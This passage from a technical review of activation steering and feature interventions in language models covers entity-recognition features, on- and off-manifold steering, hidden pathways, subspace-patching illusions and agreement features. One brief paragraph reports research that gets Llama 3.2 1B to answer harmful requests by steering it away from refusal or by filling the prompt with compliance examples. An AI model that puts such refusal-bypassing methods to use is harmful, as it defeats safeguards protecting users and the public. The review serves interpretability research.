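One possible explanation is that the feature is only part of a larger representation of familiarity. Che and Li found support for this when they built a second direction from the difference between average activations on known and unknown names. Copying that direction's natural value at the same token reproduced 27% of the difference in abstention, about twice as much as the single feature did. If so, the published steering works because setting one part to a very large value can make up for the missing parts, as may also have happened with the bridge feature.

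A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes an informal test of a whole group of features from transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation inside a layer. The author took 4,697 features that were active for Michael Jordan but not for an invented Michael Batkin, and added them on a prompt about Batkin's sport. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4% to 8.7% at a multiplier of 1, which presumably matches Jordan's own values. It reached 12.5% at a multiplier of 2 and collapsed at 5. For Jordan himself, the probability was 72.8%.

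Even thousands of features together recovered little of the natural difference. Removing them all from the Jordan prompt did no more harm than removing the same number of random features. These features concern one athlete rather than familiarity in general, so the experiment provides little evidence about the size of any group of familiarity features, but it suggests that the relevant information is widely spread.

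Another possibility is that editing a single token is not enough. The published steering was also applied to the tokens after the name, and it raised abstention by 46 points. With the high target, the feature had about the same value but only at the name, and abstention rose by only 12 points. The two experiments used different questions from the same pool, but the gap is too large for sampling to explain. Most of the published effect therefore seems to depend on the later tokens.

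Testing the feature at its natural values on those later tokens would be useful, but it might still show little effect. Ferrando and colleagues selected the feature partly because it is rarely active on text other than names, so its ordinary values there may be close to zero. However, removing a direction at one token can easily miss a dependence that is spread over many. When Che and Li set the *refusal* direction to zero at one token, refusals fell by 5 points, whereas removing it at every layer and token cut them by 45. This may explain why the weight edit in the original study had such a large effect. The name's last token still matters for abstention, because replacing the value of the broader familiarity direction there eliminated 61% of the natural difference.

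Che and Li also suggest that the push may act through later computations that ordinary variation in the feature never activates, sometimes called dormant pathways. This is possible, but a feature with the same weak effect per unit at every strength would explain the results just as well. The high target moved the feature by about 113 units on a typical question and raised abstention by 12 points. If the effect were proportional to the push, the natural target's move of about 11 units would raise abstention by a little over 1 point, and the measured increase was 1.5.

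Some evidence suggests that the direction also has ordinary effects closer to its natural range. Ferrando and colleagues measured how strongly later parts of the model attend to a name when retrieving facts about it. In 9 of 10 comparisons, steering with the unknown-name feature at a strength of 100 reduced this attention more than steering with a random feature did. By Che and Li's conversion, that strength raises the feature's value by about 28 units, which would put a typical known name near the top of the range for unknown ones. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, though, the top unknown-name feature beat only 1 of 10 random features, while the second-ranked feature beat 9.

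The fragment explanation has the most direct support, and it is compatible with the model also using other tokens. If it is correct, "unknown entity" describes a larger pattern of activity, and this feature is a small part of that pattern.

### Related features in other layers and models

In two other re-tests from 2026, features that detected unfamiliar names didn't control the model's behavior even when steered. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) used the chat version of Gemma 2 2B but a different feature, at layer 22 of 26. It was active on 88% of questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and on none of those about real ones. Amplifying it by up to 50 times didn't change how often the model refused.

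This doesn't contradict the original steering result. Ferrando and colleagues proposed that their features act partly by reducing attention to the name, and their clearest examples are in layers 18 and 20. An intervention at layer 22 can't affect those earlier layers. When Galeone and colleagues switched off attention from layer 17 onwards in a small test, refusals about invented entities rose from 60% to 75%, as expected under the proposal. But the model still answered 95% of the questions about real entities correctly, so it can't have relied much on attention in those layers to retrieve the facts.

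Galeone and colleagues argue more generally that detecting an invented entity and refusing to answer involve different directions, which they measure as about 83 degrees apart. The angle is less informative than it looks, because they built the refusal direction from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot", so adding it in the last few layers raises the probability of those words almost directly. They also found that the angle doesn't predict which behaviours a direction can steer.

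Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* repeated the search for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best feature separated known from unknown names with a score of 0.814, similar to the scores of the Gemma features, but steering with it had no effect on whether the model refused in the right cases.

Removing 200 chosen features together had a far larger effect than removing 200 random ones. The edit made the model invent things, though at first it had looked like a way to adjust the model's caution. When Vicentino had another model check the answers, wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero. A comparison with random features can show that an effect is specific to the chosen features, but in this case identifying the effect required checking the answers.

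Ferrando and colleagues had not published a reply to Che and Li by early December 2026. Some of them had already worked on detection, for which association may be enough, in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). A detector only has to track which names are made up, and it can do that whether or not the signal it uses also affects whether the model answers.

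## Steering between days of the week, on and off the activation manifold

The entity experiments controlled how far a single feature moved, but that doesn't keep the whole activation vector on the manifold. Wurgaft and colleagues studied this problem by moving a model's activations between two natural states along two paths. One path stayed near states the model reaches on ordinary questions, and the other crossed the gap between the two natural states.

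### Two paths from Tuesday to Friday

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions of the form "What day is four days after Monday?". They recorded its activation vector at layer 28 of 32 at the point where it answers, along with the probabilities it gave to each of the seven days and to all other words combined. They then averaged the vectors and probabilities over questions with the same answer, which produced one average vector and one average set of probabilities for each day. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both counted towards Wednesday.

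Next they reduced the activation vectors to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages as their estimate of the task's activation manifold. They fitted a second curve through the average outputs, after replacing each probability with its square root so that straight-line distance would sensibly measure how much two sets of probabilities differ. In both spaces the days lie in order around a loop. The outputs form a loop because the model gives most of the probability to the correct day and much of the rest to the days on either side.

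To steer from Tuesday to Friday, the researchers replaced the model's activation with a point between the Tuesday and Friday averages, and repeated this for 50 points along each path. The straight path mixes the two averages:

$$h(t) = (1-t)\,h_{\text{Tue}} + t\,h_{\text{Fri}}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Increasing $t$ is the same as adding more of a steering vector that points from Tuesday to Friday. The curved path follows the fitted loop, which passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday.

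On the curved path, probability moved steadily from Tuesday to Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated words had more total probability than any single answer.

A simplified picture helps explain the jumps. If the seven days sat at equal intervals on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22% of the radius from the centre. It would be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the radius from every day, so it wouldn't clearly represent any of them.

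The researchers made the same comparison for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They measured how well distances along the output curve matched distances between activations, taken either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. They also measured how unnatural the steered outputs were by adding up, over the points on each path, the distance $-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$ from the model's output $p$ to the nearest point $q$ on the output curve. A lower total means the outputs stayed closer to those of the unedited model.

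| Task | Distance correlation, curved | Distance correlation, straight | Unnaturalness, curved path | Unnaturalness, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers supplied the order of the days, months, letters and ages when they fitted the curves, and distances along two curves that pass through the same items in the same order will usually correlate strongly. It's also unsurprising that the curved path produced Wednesday and Thursday on the way, since it passes through the average states for those days.

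The failure of the straight path is more informative. It occurs at intermediate strengths, which might have seemed the safest. Both paths start and end at the same two averages, so an experimenter who checked only the final answer would find no difference between them.

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. They optimized only for the outputs, but the activations they found followed the curved activation path better than a straight line did (an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays). This is good evidence that the curve in the activations affects what the later layers compute. The match was far from exact, though, with an R² of only 0.47 for ages, so some activations off the curve also seem to lead to natural outputs.

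In these tasks, the quantity the researchers steered is the answer itself, and they edited it near the end of the network. Their list of what still needs testing includes refusal, sycophancy and quantities the model computes on the way to an answer.

Steering along a straight path can also change properties other than the one being steered. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, until its predictions for the next number matched that curve. They then steered the average prediction from 300 towards 700. When the average reached 500 on the straight path, the predictions had also become much more spread out. Steering along a curved path moved the average and mostly preserved the spread. If they had measured only the average, steering along the straight path would have seemed to have no side effects.

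There is also some evidence that manifolds are curved for concepts less orderly than days of the week. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) estimated the manifolds for concepts such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking, and divided distances along them by straight-line distances. The ratio was often well above 1, and in two small models, steering along curves changed behaviour more effectively than steering in straight lines. However, the formula they give divides a length in activation space by a distance between compressed codes, so a difference in scale could raise the ratio even if the manifold were flat.

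### Moving atoms or turning a cogwheel

Neuroscientists had already met this problem, because they too change the activity of some cells and watch what happens to behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, explain it with an analogy. Suppose a Martian wants to learn how a clock works and has a tool that can move any atom in it. Moving atoms one at a time would teach the Martian very little. It would be better to turn a whole cogwheel by moving all of its atoms together, keeping their relative positions. The atoms stand for neurons, and a cogwheel stands for a group of neurons whose joint activity drives a behaviour.

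Jazayeri and Afraz represent a pattern of neural activity as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. They call the part of this space filled by the patterns that occur during a task the intrinsic manifold, and it is usually small. An on-manifold perturbation moves the activity to another point on the manifold, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it outside.

A perturbation can be on-manifold for some neurons and off-manifold for the whole brain. For example, an experimenter might set two neurons to values that often occur together while a third stays at a value that never accompanies them. Jazayeri and Afraz don't regard this mismatch as a flaw. In their analogy, a Martian learns what a clock's cogwheel does by turning it while the others stay still, which also breaks the clock's usual pattern.

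At the end of the curved path between weekdays, one token at one layer has a typical Friday state, but the earlier tokens still contain a question with a different answer. The edited activation is therefore close to the manifold for that token and layer, but the model's activations taken together are not in a natural state. Any experiment that changes only part of a model has this property, so it makes little sense to require an intervention to be natural in every respect. The experimenter has to say which part of the model should stay in a natural state.

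Whether a perturbation is on-manifold matters a great deal for interpreting a null result. If an experimenter puts a group of neurons into a natural state and behaviour doesn't change, then either those neurons don't drive the behaviour or they drive it only when other neurons change too. If the state was unnatural, it is also possible that the neurons drive the behaviour through patterns the experimenter never reproduced.

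Jazayeri and Afraz are more positive about off-manifold perturbations that have a specific, predicted effect. They take such an effect as a sign that the neurons carry the relevant information and that the unnatural part of the perturbation didn't matter. This would be a generous reading of a strong feature clamp, and they warn that off-manifold activity may act through pathways unrelated to the question. In their example, researchers stimulated single cone cells in people's eyes, and the participants reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Someone who began studying colour vision this way might have missed its main principle, that it depends on three types of cone.

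They also point out that a random push in a high-dimensional space will lie almost entirely outside a small manifold. This complicates using random directions as controls for steering, because a random vector with the same length as a feature's vector may still take the model further from its natural states.

### How two natural values make an unnatural state

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that copying natural values can produce an unnatural state. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Two of the states on its edge are $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$. If an experimenter copies the first coordinate of $c + (r, 0)$ into $c + (0, r)$, the result is $c + (r, r)$, and its distance from the centre is

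$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

Each coordinate has a value that occurs naturally, but the combination never does.

Most swaps do less damage than this. If two states are drawn at random from an evenly filled disc, a swap leaves the disc only about 9.5% of the time. But the proof shows that some swaps must leave it, so an experimenter who tries enough pairs will eventually produce an unnatural state.

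Grant and colleagues extend the argument to other shapes. If a shape is convex (has no dents or holes), swapping coordinates between two of its points can produce a point outside it, unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. In such a box, any value of one coordinate can occur with any values of the others. SAE features are unlikely to be that independent, since related ones tend to fire together. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to a natural value without the features that usually fire with it may therefore move the activations to the equivalent of the empty corner outside the disc.

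Grant and colleagues also compared altered activations with natural ones in models from the Llama family. Adding a difference between average activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction and copying values along trained directions all produced vectors that differed from natural ones by more than a natural comparison set did. The SAE result doesn't carry over directly to the clamps on Claude 3 Sonnet, because those clamps kept the reconstruction error. Grant and colleagues also say that a measurable difference doesn't by itself make an experiment invalid.

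### Harmless and pernicious divergence in a small network

Grant and colleagues use the word "divergence" for an edited state's departure from the natural ones. They call it harmless if it doesn't undermine the claim the experiment is meant to support, and pernicious if it does. They illustrate the pernicious kind with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It receives four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$, and computes three hidden units:

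$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5)$$
$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The score is the sum of the three units, and a score above zero means class A. Each class has two natural states. To steer from B to A, the experimenter subtracts the average B state from the average A state, which gives $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adds this vector to the B states.

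| State | $(h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4)$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Steered B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

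Steering works in both cases, since both scores rise above zero. But in case 1 it works only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. This is a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs and affects behaviour only under the intervention. The steered score of 0.5 is also ordinary for class A, so the use of this pathway can't be detected from the output. Che and Li suggested this kind of pathway for the unknown-name feature in Gemma.

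The same network can show harmless divergence. Adding $(2, 0, 5, -3)$ to any state leaves all three units unchanged, because the contributions cancel in each formula. This vector is about seven times as long as the steering vector and takes the network far from its natural states, but it affects no later computation, whereas the shorter steering vector activates a hidden pathway. Directions that leave every unit unchanged make up the null space of a layer's weights.

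Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. A researcher who wants to know only what the whole layer does can ignore movement in its null space, because the contributions of the individual weights cancel. But those contributions are themselves unnatural, so the movement matters for claims about individual weights.

A hidden pathway may also have no visible effect until the context changes, which Grant and colleagues call a dormant behavioural change. They give the network a third class, C, and a number $k$ that represents the context:

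$$A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad B = 0.25, \qquad C = u_3 + k - 1$$

The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B. For the steered state in case 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores $k - 0.5$. The network therefore answers A, as the experimenter intended, until $k$ passes 0.75, when it switches to C. With the natural states, $u_3$ is zero and C can't win until $k$ passes 1.25. An experimenter who tested only small values of $k$ would report that steering changes the answer from B to A, and would miss that it also lowers the threshold for C from 1.25 to 0.75.

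### The illusion in subspace patching

In that network the steering vector came from a simple subtraction. Researchers can also train a direction until copying values along it has the effect they want, but this makes it easier to mistake a pathway the model doesn't normally use for its own mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input to its output. For an input $x$, its three hidden units are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the output but is always zero on natural inputs.

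Suppose an experimenter runs the network on 1 and copies in values from a run on 5, but only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the first unit, but copying the difference changes the first two units equally, so the hidden state goes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for an input of 5. The direction therefore seems to carry the input, even though the third unit, which actually carries it, still has the value 1.

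Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, using sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model predicts this partly by tracking which name came first, but had found no significant contribution from the MLP (a block of simple units) in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in that MLP so that copying activations along it from a sentence with the names in the other order would push the model towards "John".

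The trained direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for "Mary". When the researchers dropped the part of the direction in the null space of the MLP's output weights, the figure fell to 13.5%. Copying the MLP's entire hidden activation increased the preference by 8%. By contrast, a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, so that the model favoured "John" on average, and it still removed 127.5% after a similar check.

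The −8% result matters most. If the MLP normally passed on the order of the names, copying everything in it should also have pushed the model towards "John". Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely because directions like theirs should exist in almost every MLP that sits between two parts of a model that share information. In this MLP, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on the output, which leaves plenty of disconnected directions to combine with dormant ones.

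Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed the training method that Makelov and colleagues used, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a model's natural states can vary along directions that don't affect later layers, so a direction that represents something may well have a component in the null space. This seems right, so a null-space component isn't suspicious in itself.

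Their main example is less convincing. In the three-unit network, they remove the null-space part from the direction of the third unit, which really does carry the input, but they don't rescale the remaining part to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' procedure does. Copying from 5 into 1 then gives only 1.8, so this genuine direction seems to fail the check. With rescaling, the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, because in a network with one output the part outside the null space always points the same way. This small network therefore can't show whether the check works.

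Wu and colleagues also note that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they see as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so a part that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Both points are compatible with the main lesson for interpretability, that a successful intervention along a trained direction doesn't show that the model was already using that direction.

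Copying an SAE feature's natural value could go wrong in a similar way, because the encoder and decoder use different vectors. The encoder might detect a difference that doesn't affect later layers, and the decoder might then write it along a direction that does. SAE training limits this risk because the decoder learns to reconstruct natural activations, so its directions will mostly be ones along which those activations vary.

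### States that no prompt can produce

Perhaps the simplest test of whether a steered state is natural is whether any prompt could produce it. Mishra and colleagues use a counting argument to prove that almost surely none could. Every possible prompt can be listed, so the states that prompts produce are separate points in a continuous space. A steering vector would have to move the model from one of these points exactly onto another, which has probability zero. The proof covers vectors made from the difference between two averages. It also covers a vector chosen to match a natural state at one token, because the match almost surely fails at the next.

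The theorem applies to edits of any size, so it also applies to the curved path between Tuesday and Friday. A continuous curve has more points than any list of prompts can cover, so almost every state on that path is unreachable too, even though the outputs stayed close to natural ones. We therefore can't use unreachability to judge which of the two paths is better.

The theorem means that when steering makes a model behave in some way, we can't infer that a prompt could put the model in the same internal state. But a prompt might still produce a state close enough to have the same effect on the later layers, or produce the same behaviour from a very different state. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness for future work. Their proof also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds every activation.

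Their experiments give some idea of how far steering moves activations. They took activations from three small models and tried to recover the prompt one token at a time. This worked with natural activations, but with steered ones no token came close to an exact match, even at the first position. When they accepted the nearest token anyway, they usually recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. The steered states were therefore clearly separate from natural ones, but usually still closer to the states they started from than to those of other tokens.

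They also compared two ways of getting Llama 3.2 1B to answer harmful requests: steering it away from refusal and filling the prompt with examples of compliance. With 32 or 64 examples the model often complied, as it did under steering, but adding examples moved its activations further from the steered ones. Since the two methods produced similar behaviour through different internal states, finding a prompt with the same effect as steering wouldn't show that steering had used a natural mechanism.

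### Checks for divergence

No single check can establish that an edited state is natural enough. The useful ones detect different problems, and each has gaps.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the distance to the nearest natural activations | States far from anything in the sample | Whether later layers respond to the difference |
| Compare all edited activations with all natural ones | A shift in the whole collection | Natural states in the wrong context |
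| Remove the part that lies off the nearby manifold and run the model again | Effects that need the unnatural part | Dormant changes, and sharp bends in the manifold |
| Look for units that natural inputs never activate | Hidden pathways through single units | New combinations of familiar units |
| Remove the part of a direction in the next layer's null space | Directions like the one in GPT-2's MLP | Directions that only later layers ignore |
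| Compare the outputs with natural outputs | Garbled or strange answers | A normal answer by an abnormal route |
| Repeat the edit in many contexts | Dormant changes | Contexts that nobody tried |

All of these checks depend on which inputs the researcher counts as ordinary. A state may look unnatural only because the sample contained no text that would produce it. Some of the checks are also harder to apply to a language model than to a small network. For example, newly active units are easy to find with ReLU, which sets many units to exactly zero. Many current models use smoother functions, so the researcher has to choose an arbitrary threshold for counting a unit as active.

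Averages also need care, because researchers often use them as examples of natural states. In the A-and-B network, the average of the two A states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which scores zero, so the network wouldn't put it in class A.

This affects one of Grant and colleagues' checks. They move the steered state from case 1 back to the nearest point between the two natural A states, find that it no longer counts as A, and conclude that steering had worked only because of the divergence. But that nearest point is the average, which isn't a natural state either. The table of units shows that the hidden pathway is real, but the check would be better evidence for it if it had ended at a state the network reaches. The weekday curves also run through averages, though those averaged states did produce the expected days.

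Grant and colleagues found some evidence that keeping divergence small is worthwhile. In small artificial networks, they trained interventions on one group of classes and tested them on another. Interventions that had diverged more in training did worse on the new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. When they trained an intervention on a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small penalty for divergence brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. They caution that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

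## Subject-verb agreement features that pass tests of sufficiency and use

Besides the refusal direction, Che and Li tested 147 features that seemed likely to show both sufficiency and use. These features help Pythia-70M, a very small six-layer language model, choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The nurse is" and "The nurses are".

### Finding features that affect the verb

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for features that change which verb the model prefers. They trained SAEs on the outputs of every part of the model and treated each feature, and each reconstruction error, as a separate component. For a component $a$ and a pair of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", they defined the indirect effect as

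$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - m(x)$$

Here $x$ is the first input, $m$ measures how much more likely the model is to output "are" than "is", and $a'$ is the component's value on the second input. A large effect means giving this one component its plural value pushes the model towards the plural verb. Running the model once per feature would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients, which measure how quickly $m$ changes as each component changes. They call the components with large enough effects, together with the connections between them, a sparse feature circuit.

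To check a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average value and computed its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model $M$, and 0 means that it performs no better than a model with every component set to its average ($\varnothing$). About 100 components accounted for most of Pythia's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage over neurons, because some of the 100 components are reconstruction errors, which are whole vectors and can carry a lot of information. When Marks and colleagues removed the errors in the residual stream, performance fell severely.

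The reverse experiment is more relevant to whether the model uses these features. Removing a few of the circuit's components eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even when every reconstruction error stayed in place. So the model has no complete backup for these features, at least on these sentences.

Marks and colleagues also labelled the features in some smaller circuits by hand. In sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, and a third group promotes the matching verb. They caution that different people might label the same feature differently.

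### Installation, removal and rescue in numbers

Che and Li took 147 of the labelled features, spread over six points in the residual stream, one after each layer. They wrote new test sentences because 113 of the 120 published ones repeated content from the sentences that Marks and colleagues had used to find the features. The new sentences used 58 groups of nouns, with four pairs of verbs for each group, which made 232 matched pairs.

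They scored each sentence by subtracting the plural verb's logit from the singular verb's, where a logit is the raw score that a model gives a word before it computes probabilities. Let $c_0$ be the plural input and $c_1$ the singular one, and let $Z_0$ and $Z_1$ be the features' natural values on each. $Y(c, z)$ is the average score on input $c$ with the features set to $z$. The natural contrast is the difference between the unedited inputs:

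$$\Delta = Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)$$

Installation copies the singular values into the plural input, and removal copies the plural values into the singular input. Che and Li express each effect as a fraction of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)}{\Delta}$$

Downstream rescue starts with a different edit, earlier in the model, that disturbs both the features and the behaviour. With that edit still active, the experimenter restores the features to their natural values. If $Y_U$ is the score after the earlier edit and $Y_{U+R}$ is the score after restoration, then

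$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{Y_{U+R} - Y_U}{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U}$$

For the agreement features, the earlier edit changed 60 features of the embedding, the vector that represents each token before the first layer.

| Input and edit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plural, unedited | −3.21 |
| Plural, with singular values installed | +3.71 |
| Singular, unedited | +4.10 |
| Singular, with plural values copied in (removal) | −2.85 |
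| Singular, after the earlier edit | +2.89 |
| Singular, after the earlier edit and restoration | +3.95 |

The natural contrast is 7.32 logits. In terms of odds, the unedited model typically prefers the singular verb by about 60 to 1 after a singular noun, and the plural verb by about 25 to 1 after a plural noun. Installation raised the score by 6.93, or 0.946 of the contrast, and removal lowered it by 6.96, or 0.951. The earlier edit caused a loss of 1.21 logits, and restoration recovered 1.06 of them, or 0.877 of the loss.

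Errors could cancel out in these averages, so Che and Li also compared the pairs one at a time. Installation produced the right preference in 229 of 232 pairs, and the score was typically within 0.6 logits of the natural singular score.

### How much the high scores establish

The test is in one respect easier than it looks, because each input is only two tokens long and the pair differs only in the second. Copying the *entire* residual vector at that token would therefore give a score of exactly 1 at any layer. The experiment measures how much of the relevant difference lies in these 147 features, out of roughly 200,000 in the six SAEs. They account for about 95% of it, which is still impressive. Random sets of features, matched for number and for how often they are active, moved the score by at most 0.65 logits, although the edit to the agreement features was only about twice as large as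 the random edits.

The high scores also don't measure where the model computes the verb form. The last of the six points comes after the final layer, so an edit there changes the verb scores almost directly. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the next token, and a later neuron responds to the combination. Setting the neuron to the value it takes in this case is enough to produce "Prize", because that value already includes the effect of the earlier components. Similarly, the late agreement features may carry the result of a computation that happened in other features. Che and Li edited all six points together, so their scores measure only the combined effect.

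The rescue score covers only a small part of the behaviour. The earlier edit removed about a sixth of the natural contrast, and the model still assigned a much higher probability to the right verb. Restoring the features reversed most of this loss, but we can't tell whether it would reverse a much larger one equally well.

None of this seriously weakens the case that the model uses these features. They work at natural values, on new nouns and in both directions, and few representations in the literature have met all three conditions.

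### Writing the same values in two ways

Installation requires a rule for turning the requested feature values into a change to the residual stream. The scores above come from the decoder update, which is the clamping formula applied to many features at once:

$$r' = r + \sum_i (a_i^* - a_i)\,d_i$$

Here $r$ is the residual vector and $a_i^*$ is the requested value of feature $i$. As with a single clamp, encoding the edited vector may not give exactly $a_i^*$. Che and Li therefore tried a second rule, the encoder-constrained update, which searches for a change to $r$ that makes the encoder output almost exactly the requested values.

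| Measure | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average misreading on any pair (installation) | 0.21 | 0.0000003 |
| Pairs with the right verb preferred | 229 of 232 | 230 of 232 |
| Average error in the verb score, in logits | 0.60 | 1.48 |
| Installation | 0.946 | 0.799 |
| Removal | 0.951 | 0.981 |
| Rescue | 0.877 | 0.560 |

Matching the requested values more exactly made the model's behaviour less like its natural behaviour. This can happen because later layers receive only the residual stream, not the encoder's readings, and the two rules change the residual stream differently.

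A thermometer works in much the same way. Suppose we want a room to be as warm as the one next door. We could turn on the heating until the thermometer shows roughly the right temperature, or hold the thermometer in our hands until it shows exactly the right one. The second method brings the reading closer to the target but hardly warms the room.

This could easily happen in Pythia. Its residual vector has 512 dimensions, and the six points have an average of about 25 agreement features each. Many different changes to the vector would therefore produce the required feature activations in the encoder but affect later layers differently. The decoder's directions are probably a better choice because SAE training fits them to reconstruct natural activations.

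The choice of rule matters most for installation and rescue. The difference in removal is small enough to be due to chance, so either rule gives evidence that the model uses the features. If Che and Li had counted only how often the model preferred the right verb, the two rules would have looked equally good.

### Directions that pass one test and fail another

Tests that install the agreement features and tests that remove them give nearly the same result. Che and Li found a very different pattern for abstention on questions about unfamiliar names. They swapped natural values between matched questions along the broader known–unknown direction in Gemma 2 2B and along a direction built the same way in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets and also includes the two Gemma entity features, which had little effect at natural values in the earlier tests.

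| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement features (147) | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Llama known–unknown direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Gemma known–unknown direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Gemma unknown-name feature | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not run |
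| Gemma known-name feature | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not run |

Llama abstained on 120 of 400 questions about known names and 299 of 400 about unknown ones. Installing the unknown-name values for one direction at one token raised abstentions on known names to 280, which nearly reproduced the behaviour. But replacing the unknown-name values with known-name ones lowered abstentions on unknown names only to 287. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that this direction explains abstention or that it hardly matters, depending on the test.

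Gemma's direction shows the opposite pattern, since removing it has a much larger effect than installing it. All four intervals for the single entity features include zero, but with only 148 question pairs, moderate effects remain possible.

The comparison with the agreement features is also uneven because it sets one feature, at one layer and one token, against 147 features spread through the whole model. An entity question contains more than the last token of the name, so even copying all the activations at that token might not reproduce the full difference. The agreement result shows that a representation can score close to 1, but not that a single SAE feature can.

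### Either feature, or both

Two toy circuits, the OR and AND gates mentioned with the alarm clocks, can produce the patterns seen in Llama and Gemma. Suppose two features, A and B, are both on when the model shows a behaviour and both off when it doesn't. In the OR circuit either feature is enough to produce the behaviour, and in the AND circuit the behaviour requires both. The table adds a circuit in which each feature contributes half of the behaviour.

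| Test | Either is enough | Both are needed | Each adds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install A when both are off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Remove A when both are on | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Restore A after an earlier edit turned both off | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
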